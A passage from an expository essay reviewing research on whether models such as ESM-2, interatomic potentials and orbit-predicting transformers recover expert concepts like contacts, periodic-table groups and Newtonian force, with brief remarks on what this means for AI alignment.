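Thorstenson treats the loss as an upper limit on the effect of training overlap, because the new proteins may also be harder. The loss is also roughly what one would expect if ESM-2 relies on stored coevolution statistics, because a protein with few known relatives gives a model little coevolution to learn from. A Potts model would have the same difficulty.

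Recovery also varied with the kind of model. ProGen2, which predicts each amino acid only from those before it, has no head that finds contacts well. The best head of its larger version had a precision of 0.193 on the older proteins, compared with 0.678 for ESM-2. This result, like ProtXLNet's weak attention to binding sites, fits the view that concepts are merely convergent, but the models also differ in design and training data.

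### Recognising pieces of familiar proteins

Zhang and colleagues give reason to doubt that ESM-2 learned the physics of folding, which would let it work out contacts for any sequence. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many similar sequences were in its training data, whereas the physics is the same for rare and common proteins.

Their other reason comes from isoforms, variant proteins that a cell makes from the same gene by leaving out some of its pieces. One variant of human myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of the spiral segments called helices. Without them, an oily cleft would be exposed to water, so the rest of the protein probably could not keep its shape. But a structure predictor built on ESM-2 gives what remains almost the same shape as in the complete protein. The pattern held for many of the 18 isoforms they tested. AlphaFold2, which reads an alignment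 and learned from known structures, made the same apparent mistake. These predictions are probably wrong, but nobody has measured the isoforms' real shapes to confirm it.

To see what ESM-2 uses instead, Zhang and colleagues hid an entire sequence except for two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed more. For segments fairly close together on the chain, the model recovered half of the contacts once about 16 neighbouring amino acids were revealed on each side. Revealing neighbours worked about three times as well as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. Recovery was often abrupt. In a starch-binding protein, the model found no contact between two helices with 13 neighbours visible on each side, but recovered it completely with 14.

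They infer that ESM-2 recognises short stretches of sequence and has stored which ones occur together. A rough calculation supports this. Storing all the pairwise couplings for 20,000 protein families of average length would take about 261 billion parameters. Storing only those for positions that touch would take about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 models stop improving much. Reusing the same stretches across families would reduce the number further.

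### Renaming the amino acids

If ESM-2 infers contacts from coevolution the way a Potts model does, changing the letters that stand for amino acids should not affect its predictions. Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested this by assigning each of the 20 amino acids a new letter, never using the same one twice, and applying the change to every sequence in a family.

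A toy alignment of four sequences shows the effect of the renaming. K, E, A and G stand for lysine, glutamate, alanine and glycine. The renaming turns K into W, E into P, A into D and G into L, and reassigns the other 16 letters in the same way.

| Sequence | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K A E | W D P |
| 2 | K G E | W L P |
| 3 | E A K | P D W |
| 4 | E G K | P L W |

In the original version, half of the sequences have K in column 1, half have E in column 3, and half have both. The covariance of K and E is therefore 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4. In the renamed version, W and P occur together equally often, so their covariance is also 1/4. Columns 1 and 2 vary independently in both versions. K and A occur together in a quarter of the original sequences, as expected by chance, and so do W and D after the renaming. Any method that uses only these frequencies must therefore link columns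 1 and 3 in both versions.

Batra and Keluskar prove the general result for two ways of fitting Potts models. With the shortcut that inverts the covariance table, renaming only reorders the table's rows and columns. The inverse has the same numbers in the new order, so the coupling strengths, which are sums of squares, stay the same. The proof requires that the fitting procedure treat all amino acids alike and that the alignment's gap symbol keep its name. In practice, the scores before and after renaming differed only by rounding error.

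For each protein, they took the *L*/2 strongest contacts predicted from the original sequence and calculated the overlap, which is the share of those contacts that the model predicted again after renaming. Some renamings were completely random. Others swapped letters only within groups of chemically similar amino acids, such as lysine and arginine, which are both positively charged.

| Model | Tested on | Overlap, random renaming | Overlap, renaming within groups |
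|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 9 proteins | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 4 families | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, 120 million parameters | 3 proteins | 0.056 | 0.414 |
| Potts model (inverse covariance) | same alignments as MSA Transformer | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An overlap of 0.015 is about what chance would give. For ubiquitin, a protein of 76 amino acids, three random renamings left ESM-2 with 1, 0 and 0 of its original 38 contacts.

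The gap remains when both kinds of renaming change about the same number of letters. Renaming within groups changes only 15, because five amino acids have no close partner. When Batra and Keluskar moved 14 to 16 letters into different groups, ESM-2's overlap was 0.026. They also controlled for the number of altered positions. In cytochrome c, a protein of 104 amino acids, a renaming within groups altered 76 positions and left an overlap of 0.699. Putting random amino acids at the same 76 positions gave an overlap of 0.013.

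The change also makes most of ESM-2's predictions wrong. On ubiquitin, ESM-2's precision was 0.737 (28 correct pairs out of 38) and the Potts model's was 0.316 (12 out of 38). After random renaming, ESM-2's fell to 0.053 (2 out of 38), while the Potts model kept its 12 correct pairs. ESM-2 also failed when the component trained to read its contacts was used instead of the categorical Jacobian, with an overlap of 0.028 after random renaming and 0.793 after renaming within groups. ESM-2's predictions of how mutations affect a protein also became much less accurate.

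Larger models did no better after random renaming. Across five sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the overlap went from 0.042 to 0.035. The overlap after renaming within groups rose with size, so larger models seem to better capture which amino acids are alike but are no less dependent on their names. Batra and Keluskar call this dependence "alphabet anchoring".

*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, by Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, suggests how the dependence might arise in ESM-2. The researchers studied two proteins in which revealing a few extra amino acids suddenly allows the model to find a contact. In the successful run, they replaced the values of sparse autoencoder features with those from the failed run. Some of the early features that mattered respond to particular letters, such as one that switches on two positions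 before an isoleucine. These features help activate later ones that respond to whole protein families, and the contact prediction depends on both. If isoleucine were assigned a different letter, the early feature would no longer switch on in the right place. The study covers only two proteins, and the researchers could not identify every feature that mattered, but it provides causal evidence that recognizing familiar sequences contributes to the predictions.

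### A fairer comparison and the problem of unfamiliar proteins

The comparison between ESM-2 and the Potts model is somewhat unfair. Researchers fit a new Potts model to the renamed alignment, so it can learn the new letters, whereas ESM-2 receives one renamed sequence and can use only what it learned from natural proteins. Even if ESM-2 had stored perfect coevolution statistics for every family, they would be in terms of the original letters, and it could still fail. The ESM-2 result is therefore consistent with the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the model stores these statistics, but it shows that the model cannot apply them when the letters change.

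MSA Transformer is a fairer test because it reads a whole alignment, including the renamed one, when it makes predictions. It has all the information the Potts model uses, and its overlap still falls to 0.147. That is higher than ESM-2's 0.015, but the two models were tested on different sets of proteins, so the difference could have several causes.

Other evidence suggests that MSA Transformer uses the alignment for more than recognizing the family. *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships* (Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol, 2022) tested it on artificial sequences generated from Potts models, so the coupled positions were known. When the sequences had no shared ancestry, a fitted Potts model found the coupled pairs better than MSA Transformer did. When the sequences descended from common ancestors, the Potts model's accuracy fell two to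 three times as much as MSA Transformer's. Correlations that come from ancestry therefore affect MSA Transformer less. Its attention also tracks how closely any two sequences in the alignment are related. But the artificial sequences imitated natural families and kept the usual letters, so recognizing the family could still have helped.

After removing closely related sequences from the data, Khatri and colleagues compared how well a Potts model and MSA Transformer reproduced how often combinations of several amino acids occur. The Potts model did better, even though it has about 10,000 times fewer parameters.

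A more general objection is that renamed proteins are unlike any in nature. Neural networks often fail on inputs far from their training data, so the collapse may have happened only because the sequences are strange. Batra and Keluskar measured strangeness by how much renaming lowered the probability that ESM-2 gives to a sequence's amino acids. Stranger sequences did tend to have lower overlap, with a rank correlation of −0.70.

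They argue that strangeness explains only part of the loss of overlap. When letters were renamed at random, measured strangeness stopped rising after six letters had been renamed, but the overlap kept falling, from 0.354 with six letters to 0.015 with all twenty. When letters were renamed within groups, the sequences became steadily stranger to the model, but the overlap stayed above 0.65. Strangeness accounted for 49% of the variation in overlap, and adding the type of renaming raised this to 62%.

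This reply is only partly convincing. Once a model predicts a sequence very poorly, the probability has little room to fall further, so the measure could stop rising even as the sequences move further from the training data. A single number may also miss the kind of strangeness that matters for contacts. Renaming within groups produces sequences with a natural pattern of oily and charged positions, which may be what makes them familiar enough for the model to handle.

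The sample is also small, with nine short proteins of 51 to 164 amino acids. One of the best studied, a part of protein G, which bacteria use to bind antibodies, is an exception. Renaming within groups left it with an overlap of only 0.071, compared with 0.675 for ubiquitin. Random renaming ruined the predictions for every protein, but how much chemical similarity protected them varied widely, and nobody has explained why. The finer scores in BLOSUM62 did not reliably predict the damage either. Their correlation with overlap was −0.43 for ubiquitin and −0.11 for protein G.

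Batra and Keluskar tested only existing models, without retraining them. Training on proteins with a single new set of names would probably not show why they failed, because a model could come to depend just as much on the new names. A more informative experiment would give each protein family its own random renaming during training, so that remembering particular letters would help little. If a model trained this way could infer contacts from a renamed alignment, the present failure would reflect what ordinary training rewards rather than a limit of the networks.

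### The same contacts by a different route

Renaming the amino acids is an unusual invariance test because it changes the chemistry. A protein with tryptophan in place of every lysine would probably not fold in the same way. A biochemist who reasoned from charge and size would fail the test too, and we would not conclude that the biochemist had no concept of a contact. The names are irrelevant only to someone who infers contacts from the frequencies in an alignment. The test therefore shows that these models do not rely only on inferring contacts this way, but it leaves open whether they have the concept.

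The isoforms test whether the model instead predicts contacts from the physics of folding. A change that should affect the structure had almost no effect on the prediction. Together, the results fit a model that recognises familiar pieces of protein and recalls which ones touch. For a natural protein with many known relatives, this gives mostly correct contacts, often more of them than the experts' method finds. The difference between these methods appears only when someone alters the sequence so that they would predict different contacts.

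For the same reason, a language model that agrees with people about which acts are harmful may do so because it recognises familiar descriptions of harm. Testing it on more examples of the same kind would not reveal this. A better test would be to describe a harmful act in invented words, define them, and check whether the model still judges the act harmful.

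## Chemistry models, the periodic table and convergence between models

The periodic table puts elements that behave similarly in the same column, called a group. Sodium and potassium, for example, are both in the first group, and both are soft metals that react violently with water.

### Learning the elements from formulas and from text

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Atom2Vec*, tried to recover the groups from chemical formulas alone. They took roughly 60,000 known inorganic compounds, ignored how the atoms are arranged, and recorded what each element appears with. In Bi₂Se₃, for instance, three selenium atoms appear with two bismuth atoms. They then counted how often each element occurs in each setting. For the four compounds Bi₂Se₃, Bi₂S₃, Sb₂Se₃ and Sb₂O₃, part of the table would look like this:

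| Element | Three atoms, with two of bismuth | Three atoms, with two of antimony |
|---|---|---|
| Selenium | 1 | 1 |
| Sulfur | 1 | 0 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 |

Sulfur and oxygen share no setting, so their rows look unrelated. But selenium occurs in both settings, which suggests that the settings are alike and that sulfur and oxygen are too. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to summarise a table with fewer numbers, captures this indirect similarity. The best one-number summary of each row is its component along (1, 1)/√2, which is 1.41 for selenium and 0.71 for both sulfur and oxygen. Zhou and colleagues reweighted the full table and kept up to 20 numbers per element.

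They then clustered 34 elements by these numbers and reported that the clusters matched the groups of the periodic table exactly, although their detailed results show only a partial match. The alkali metals, the alkaline earth metals, the oxygen family and the halogens each had their own region, but three groups from the middle of the table merged into one cluster. Thallium, which belongs to one of those three, ended up near the alkali metals. This may not be a mistake, since chemists know of similarities between thallium and the alkali metals.

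Elements in the same group tend to combine with other elements in the same proportions, so formulas contain a lot of information about the groups. Dmitri Mendeleev relied on those proportions when he drew up his periodic table in 1869. As with BLOSUM62, the expert and the algorithm worked from similar evidence.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues started from text instead in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They collected 3.3 million scientific abstracts and kept the 1.5 million most relevant to inorganic materials. A simple network called Word2vec gave each word a list of 200 numbers and adjusted the lists to predict which other words appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. When the researchers plotted the lists for 100 element names in two dimensions, the layout resembled the periodic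 table.

Word2vec was given no labels, but it could pick up groups such as the alkali metals and halogens from the abstracts it was trained on, because the chemists who wrote them already think in those terms. This qualifies what Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab, which was that the algorithm had learned the periodic table without being told anything about materials science. Atom2Vec was not trained on chemists' writing, so it could not have learned the groups this way.

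Like Word2vec, a language model that learns about fairness from human writing learns from people who already have the concept. This makes recovery more likely, but it also makes success little evidence of whether a learner would form the concept independently. The kind of text also matters. Word2vec did substantially worse on materials science analogies when Tshitoyan and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia instead of scientific abstracts, even though Wikipedia has about ten times as much text.

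The word lists contained some information that no abstract stated. The researchers ranked compounds by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, and excluded any compound that the abstracts had linked to the topic. Physics calculations were available for many of the remaining compounds. In these calculations, the ten highest-ranked compounds averaged 3.6 times the candidates' average on a standard measure of thermoelectric performance.

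### Learning from atoms and energies

Many newer chemistry models learn from physics calculations. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts a material's energy and the forces on its atoms from the element and position of each atom. It is trained on the results of approximate quantum-mechanical calculations, not on anything chemists have written about the elements.

Li and Walsh (2025), in *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, compared seven of these models. Each model has its own internal coordinates, so Li and Walsh described every atom by how similar its activations were to those of 100 reference atoms in the same model. Under this description, all seven models had a similar layout of the periodic table, with fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine in order along a smooth path. An untrained network had no such structure, so the layout comes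 from training.

Li and Walsh also trained a model further on copper alone. Its activations for gold atoms shrank towards zero, and it wrongly predicted that two gold atoms repel each other. A different training method preserved both the activations and the correct prediction. This suggests that the model uses the representation in those activations, but it is weaker evidence than a direct intervention on the activations because the extra training also changed the model's parameters.

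Training on energies does not always produce the groups. In *Multitask learning with semiempirical orbital charges enables sample-efficient MLIPs* (2026), models trained only on energies did not cluster similar metals such as silver and copper, but models that also learned to predict electric charges did. The comparison covers only transition metals and relies on a mapping method that Li and Walsh avoided because it distorts distances. Still, the result is consistent with the view that whether a model recovers the groups depends on its training task.

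Chemists have also looked for the chemical bond, which is harder to test because quantum mechanics gives it no unique definition. *In the age of big data and AI* (Al-Fahdi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of crystals in which nearly all the methods based on distances between atoms miss the bonds between metal atoms. A method based on electrons finds those bonds but is worse at detecting when two phosphorus atoms become bonded. So there is no single answer to whether a model's structure matches "the experts' concept" of a bond. The same problem will arise with fairness, which people also define in competing ways.

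Al-Fahdi and colleagues used 5,978 crystals to fit linear probes to two models, Allegro and MACE, which had been trained on energies and forces but not given any of the quantities the probes predicted. In Allegro, the probes accounted for 99% of the variation in one standard measure of bond strength and 98% in a measure of bond order (roughly, whether a bond is single, double or triple). In MACE, a probe accounted for 97% of the variation in atomic charge.

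High scores like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, used more flexible probes on two other models and compared them with a predictor given only the chemical formula. The formula alone accounted for 89% of the variation in formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. For the band gap, which determines whether a material conducts electricity, the formula accounted for 70% of the variation and the better model's activations accounted for 91%. The models were not trained on band gaps, so the extra 21 points are better evidence of recovery than the 91% score.

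### Comparing two models by their nearest neighbours

All of these studies compare a model with something chemists had already named. Researchers can also compare models directly with each other. Suppose one model receives the positions of atoms and another receives molecules written as text. Their activations have different lengths and meanings, but we can still ask whether they treat the same molecules as similar. Here are some invented distances between the activations for three molecules:

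| Pair | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Methanol and ethanol | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ethanol and benzene | 4 | 0.9 |
| Methanol and benzene | 5 | 0.7 |

In both models, methanol and ethanol are each other's nearest neighbours. Benzene's nearest neighbour is ethanol in model A but methanol in model B. The nearest neighbours therefore match for two of the three molecules, even though the models' distances are on different scales.

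Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, used a refined version of this comparison. Let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of molecules *i* and *j* in one model, minus the average similarity, and let *L*ᵢⱼ be the same for the other model. Their score is

*A*(*K*,*L*) / √( *A*(*K*,*K*) *A*(*L*,*L*) )

where *A*(*K*,*L*) adds up *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ over the pairs in which *j* is among the 25 nearest neighbours of *i* in both models. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. With 50,000 structures, two unrelated models would share only about 25 × 25 / 50,000 ≈ 0.01 neighbours per structure, so even a low score can be far above chance.

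The study lists 59 models: 34 that take the positions of atoms as input, 4 small-molecule models that mostly read text notations, 11 protein models, 9 entries for general language models, and a random baseline. The number of distinct networks is closer to 50, because the 9 language model entries are three models each tested with three kinds of input, and some of the other networks also appear more than once.

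Models with the same kind of input agreed most. Text-based and position-based models agreed less, but their agreement still exceeded the highest scores that earlier researchers had found between language and image models. Sequence-based and structure-based protein models agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of text-based and position-based models for small molecules.

Edamadaka and colleagues also found that models with smaller errors in predicting energy were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Shared training data could explain part of this, because the test materials came from a dataset that UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained on. Training on it would make a model both more accurate and more like UMA Medium. But the trend also appeared within families of models as they grew larger, so shared data is probably not the whole explanation.

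### Training data, design and accuracy

An earlier abstract of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* covered 49 models and was more cautious than the December 2025 version. It described the agreement across kinds of input as "modest", mentioned only "some hint" of convergence, and named training data, rather than network design, as the main influence on the representations. It did not report the link between convergence and accuracy. The December 2025 version leads with that link and describes the models as "highly aligned", although it still says that training data governs the representations of familiar materials.

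The two claims are compatible, since accuracy could increase agreement while most of the remaining differences come from the data. The main evidence for the role of data is that two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two models with the same design but different data. Design and training method also matter. In the Orb family of models, a version trained to respect physical symmetries agreed strongly with models that have those symmetries built in, while a version without this training agreed only weakly.

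Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement overall in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*. They tried to reconstruct one model's activations from another's with a linear formula. Across four models, the average error was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is usually the worst. An error of that size leaves 44% (0.66²) of the variation unexplained. The average error was 0.31 between versions of a single design trained on different data. This suggests that design matters a good deal, although the four models also differed in their data.

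These results conflict less than they seem to, because models can share the information needed for a prediction while differing in much else. Chorna and colleagues point out that training on energy constrains a model's activations only weakly, since the model could put the energy in one number and fill the rest with unrelated details. Li and Walsh found that their seven models shared a broad layout but had low agreement on which atoms were nearest neighbours, with scores below 0.38 for every pair. Even so, Stepurko and Laulainen trained a linear predictor on one model's activations, applied it to another model's activations after a linear translation, and kept most of the accuracy.

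### Agreement, truth and human concepts

Models can agree without having found the truth, and the clearest evidence for this comes from the same study. Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained mainly on inorganic materials a set of large, complex molecules unlike their training data. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet they agreed more than they had on familiar materials, by measures that compare the whole set of activations. The researchers conclude that the models had collapsed onto a shared representation that lacks important chemical information. For instance, models that encoded little beyond a molecule's size would agree on which molecules were alike but would be useless to a chemist.

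Models can also learn the same mistakes from their data. Stepurko and Laulainen note that standard quantum calculations underestimate real band gaps by roughly 30 to 50%, and that their probes reproduce this error. Adding more models trained on the same calculations would increase agreement without correcting the error. The Decoder's news report on the study mentions a similar result, in which models often gave the same wrong answers to a set of hard science questions.

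Agreement between models also doesn't show that they have human concepts, since two models could get a perfect score if both arranged molecules by a property no chemist has named. In MACE, Al-Fahdi and colleagues found that the direction with the most variation tracks electric charge and the next tracks bond strength, but together these account for only 37% of the variation. The rest may include other known concepts, unknown ones or noise. To tell these apart, researchers need to compare models with experts' concepts as well as with each other. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues propose doing this in astronomy by measuring convergence against the physical quantities astronomers already use.

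Some readers interested in AI alignment took the study by Edamadaka and colleagues as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. It supports two of the hypothesis's three claims. Different learners arrived at partly similar representations, as the convergence claim predicts. The representations were also simple, which fits the abstractability claim. About 5 dimensions were enough to describe the activations for small molecules, and about 10 for a varied set of materials, although the models use hundreds of numbers. But the study provides almost no evidence on whether the shared concepts are human ones, which is the claim that matters most for values.

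The results on unfamiliar molecules also favour a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which concepts are merely convergent. On those molecules, the models clustered according to their design rather than their training data. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but had little in common with the other accurate models. A defender of the unique version could reply that MACE-OFF does worse than Orb on a broader range of molecules, so it may not predict well in general.

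### One molecule in several notations

Chemistry also allows a cleaner invariance test than renaming amino acids, because chemists can write the same molecule in many ways. The amino acid alanine is also called 2-aminopropanoic acid. In SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule atom by atom, it can be written as CC(N)C(=O)O or, starting from the other end, OC(=O)C(C)N. A model that represents the molecule itself should give the same answer for all four forms.

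*Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations* (Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often fail this test, giving different answers about the same molecule when its notation changes. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) had already reported inconsistent results when models translated between ways of naming a molecule. It suggested that this happens partly because language models split SMILES strings into pieces that do not correspond to parts of the molecule.

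Newer models handle notation better. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier models almost never produced the correct systematic name from a SMILES string, whereas OpenAI's o3-mini did so for about 80% of one set of molecules when given enough reasoning effort. But a model that translates a notation correctly may still give inconsistent answers to other questions about the molecule.

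Edamadaka and colleagues saw a similar dependence on notation in the activations. When they gave language models SMILES strings, the activations agreed strongly with those of specialised text-based chemistry models. But they described one language model's representations as close to noise when it was given a list of atomic positions instead. They converted every SMILES string to a single standard form before giving it to the text-based models, so their agreement scores do not show whether those models treat two spellings of the same molecule alike.

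## Planetary orbits: Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. An ellipse is a stretched circle, and a few numbers describe it completely, such as half its length (*a*), half its width (*b*) and the direction of its long axis. Kepler's laws use these numbers and the planet's current place on the curve to predict its position at any later date. The laws describe the orbit as a whole but don't explain why it has that shape.

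Isaac Newton explained it with a force. A planet and the sun attract each other with strength

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The force determines how the planet's velocity is changing at this moment, so Newton's method builds up an orbit one short step at a time. If an astronomer records the planet's position at intervals of Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

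next = 2 × current − previous + *A* Δ*t*²

where *A* is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and the interval is 0.2. The star is at (0, 0), and the planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The acceleration points towards the star, so *A* = (−1, 0), and the next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0 + 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199). This matches the exact answer to three decimal places, and the calculation used only the last two positions. The same law also covers problems outside the reach of Kepler's ellipses, such as a falling apple or a comet that passes close to Jupiter.

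For a single planet around a known star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force give the same predictions. Anyone who has the planet's position and velocity can work out its ellipse, and the reverse is also true. Accurate prediction therefore can't show which concept a model has formed.

Recordings of an orbit sometimes can't rule out a wrong law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a pull that grows in proportion to distance, like that of a spring, in units where both pulls equal 1 at distance 1. An object at that distance with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under both laws, so even an endless and perfectly precise recording of its path could not distinguish them. A different experiment would distinguish them immediately. If the object is released from rest at distance 2, its acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under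 the spring-like pull.

### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's concept of force. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of random mass. They left out the pull between planets, so every orbit is an exact ellipse, and their program calculated the planets' positions by solving Kepler's equation.

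The researchers represented each system as a sequence of positions, recorded either weekly or every six months. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, like words in a text. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each is about 0.014 units wide. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the full set of 20 billion tokens. The model had 109 million parameters, and its only task was to predict the next position.

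On new solar systems, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (*R*² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the model learns new tasks. Many different rules can fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it favours among them. A model that has formed Newton's concept of an orbit should favour rules that depend on what is relevant in Newton's theory. The researchers' procedure for testing this is called an inductive bias probe.

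1. Write down the state, meaning everything that matters according to the expert theory. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. In the orbit tasks, each answer was a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and the model received 100 examples.
3. Train a separate copy of the model further on each task.
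4. Run all 100 copies on the same new orbits and record their answers.
5. For each pair of orbits, average the squared difference between the two answers over the 100 tasks.

If the model extrapolates from the state, it should give nearly the same answer in every task for two orbits in nearly the same state, and usually different answers for orbits in very different states. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks on an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input.

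The transformer did poorly. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states. The result was much the same in a variant where each system had only two bodies and the model was also given two answers from each test orbit.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model further to predict force. Their first test used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the correct force at 1% of the recorded positions. The model predicted the force poorly at the remaining positions, and many arrows had the wrong length or direction. The oracle, which looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states, predicted the forces well.

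They then used about 10,000 simulated systems and looked only at the strength of the force. To see what law the model's predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short, accurate formula. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
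| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |
| Oracle, all five samples | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it made up a different law for each sample. That wording may suggest that the network contains five separate laws, but the formulas are poor evidence for this, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when nothing simple fits. They do show that the predictions follow no stable law.

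The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the planets' masses and the transformer received only their positions. The simulated planets are so light that their masses barely affect their orbits, so the transformer had almost no way to infer the masses. A planet a thousand times heavier than another would follow practically the same path, although the force on it would be a thousand times stronger.

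Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test system, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies closer in mass, where the motion of both bodies carries information about their masses. The resulting formula, *m*₁/*e*^*r*, was still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they had rescaled the forces so that each planet's strongest force was 1, which removes the effect of its mass. So the model did fail, though the oracle's success makes its failure look somewhat worse than it was.

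A smaller experiment tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's full path of 450 positions, with the strength of the force at ten of them, but the prompt did not label these numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Newer models may well do better, but training on large amounts of physics text was not enough for these three to apply Newton's law without a hint.

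### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on lists of moves from 20 million games, without giving them the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

The state here is the position of all the pieces, and each small task assigned every board a random label of 0 or 1. Different move orders can lead to the same board. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same answer for the same board, and the other measures how well it separates different boards. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for separation.

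The networks had more trouble separating two different boards when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's separation score was 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and all five kinds of network showed this gap. When the researchers trained a network further to output the board itself, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had evidently grouped boards by their legal next moves, because training on next moves rewards a network for telling apart boards that call for different moves now.

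But this can't be all they retained. Boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, so a network that kept only the current list would soon start making illegal moves. Training on games also helped the networks learn new tasks about the board. The transformer correctly identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that learned the task from scratch. The networks seem to have retained a lot of information about the board while tending to group boards by their legal moves when they learned something new.

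Ordinary linear probes have trouble with such cases. Vafa and colleagues point out that probe results for Othello depend on how the researcher describes the board, such as whether the colours are swapped according to whose turn it is. Their method avoids this problem because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

### Repairing the map

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to the bins. A network starts by giving each token a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn during training which bins are close together.

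In the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, this had only partly happened. Linear probes on the token lists recovered the *x* and *y* coordinates with an *R*² of about 0.86. In the best linear reconstruction, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't calculate 1/*r*² without an accurate distance, and Liu and colleagues argue that the poor map kept the model from learning Newton's law. They acknowledge that the map might exist in a form that linear probes miss. The model predicts positions precisely, so it must make up for the poor map somehow.

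To see when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on simple waves in one dimension. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error of the map was roughly

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Finer bins make positions more precise but the map harder to learn. The benefit of more data also tailed off in larger experiments, which may explain why 20 billion tokens were not enough for 7,000 bins.

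One remedy is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When a model generates a long orbit, it uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up, and the simulated planet often falls into the sun or flies off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training while keeping the target exact, which trains the network to correct errors instead of amplifying them. With a suitable amount of noise, models with continuous coordinates beat models with bins at every amount of data they tried.

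### Two positions or a hundred

Even then, the model did not consistently learn Newton's concept. Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the force and the properties of the ellipse throughout the network, and recorded the best result for each. They suspected that the amount of history mattered, so they compared a model that could use the last 100 positions with one that could use only the last two.

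| Positions available | *R*² for the ellipse | *R*² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With a long history of positions, the network represented the ellipse almost perfectly. This is an efficient way to predict, since a network can fit a curve to the past positions and continue along it. With only two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly, which matches the step-by-step calculation at the start of this section. As the history grew longer between these extremes, the representation of the ellipse gradually improved and the representation of the force got worse.

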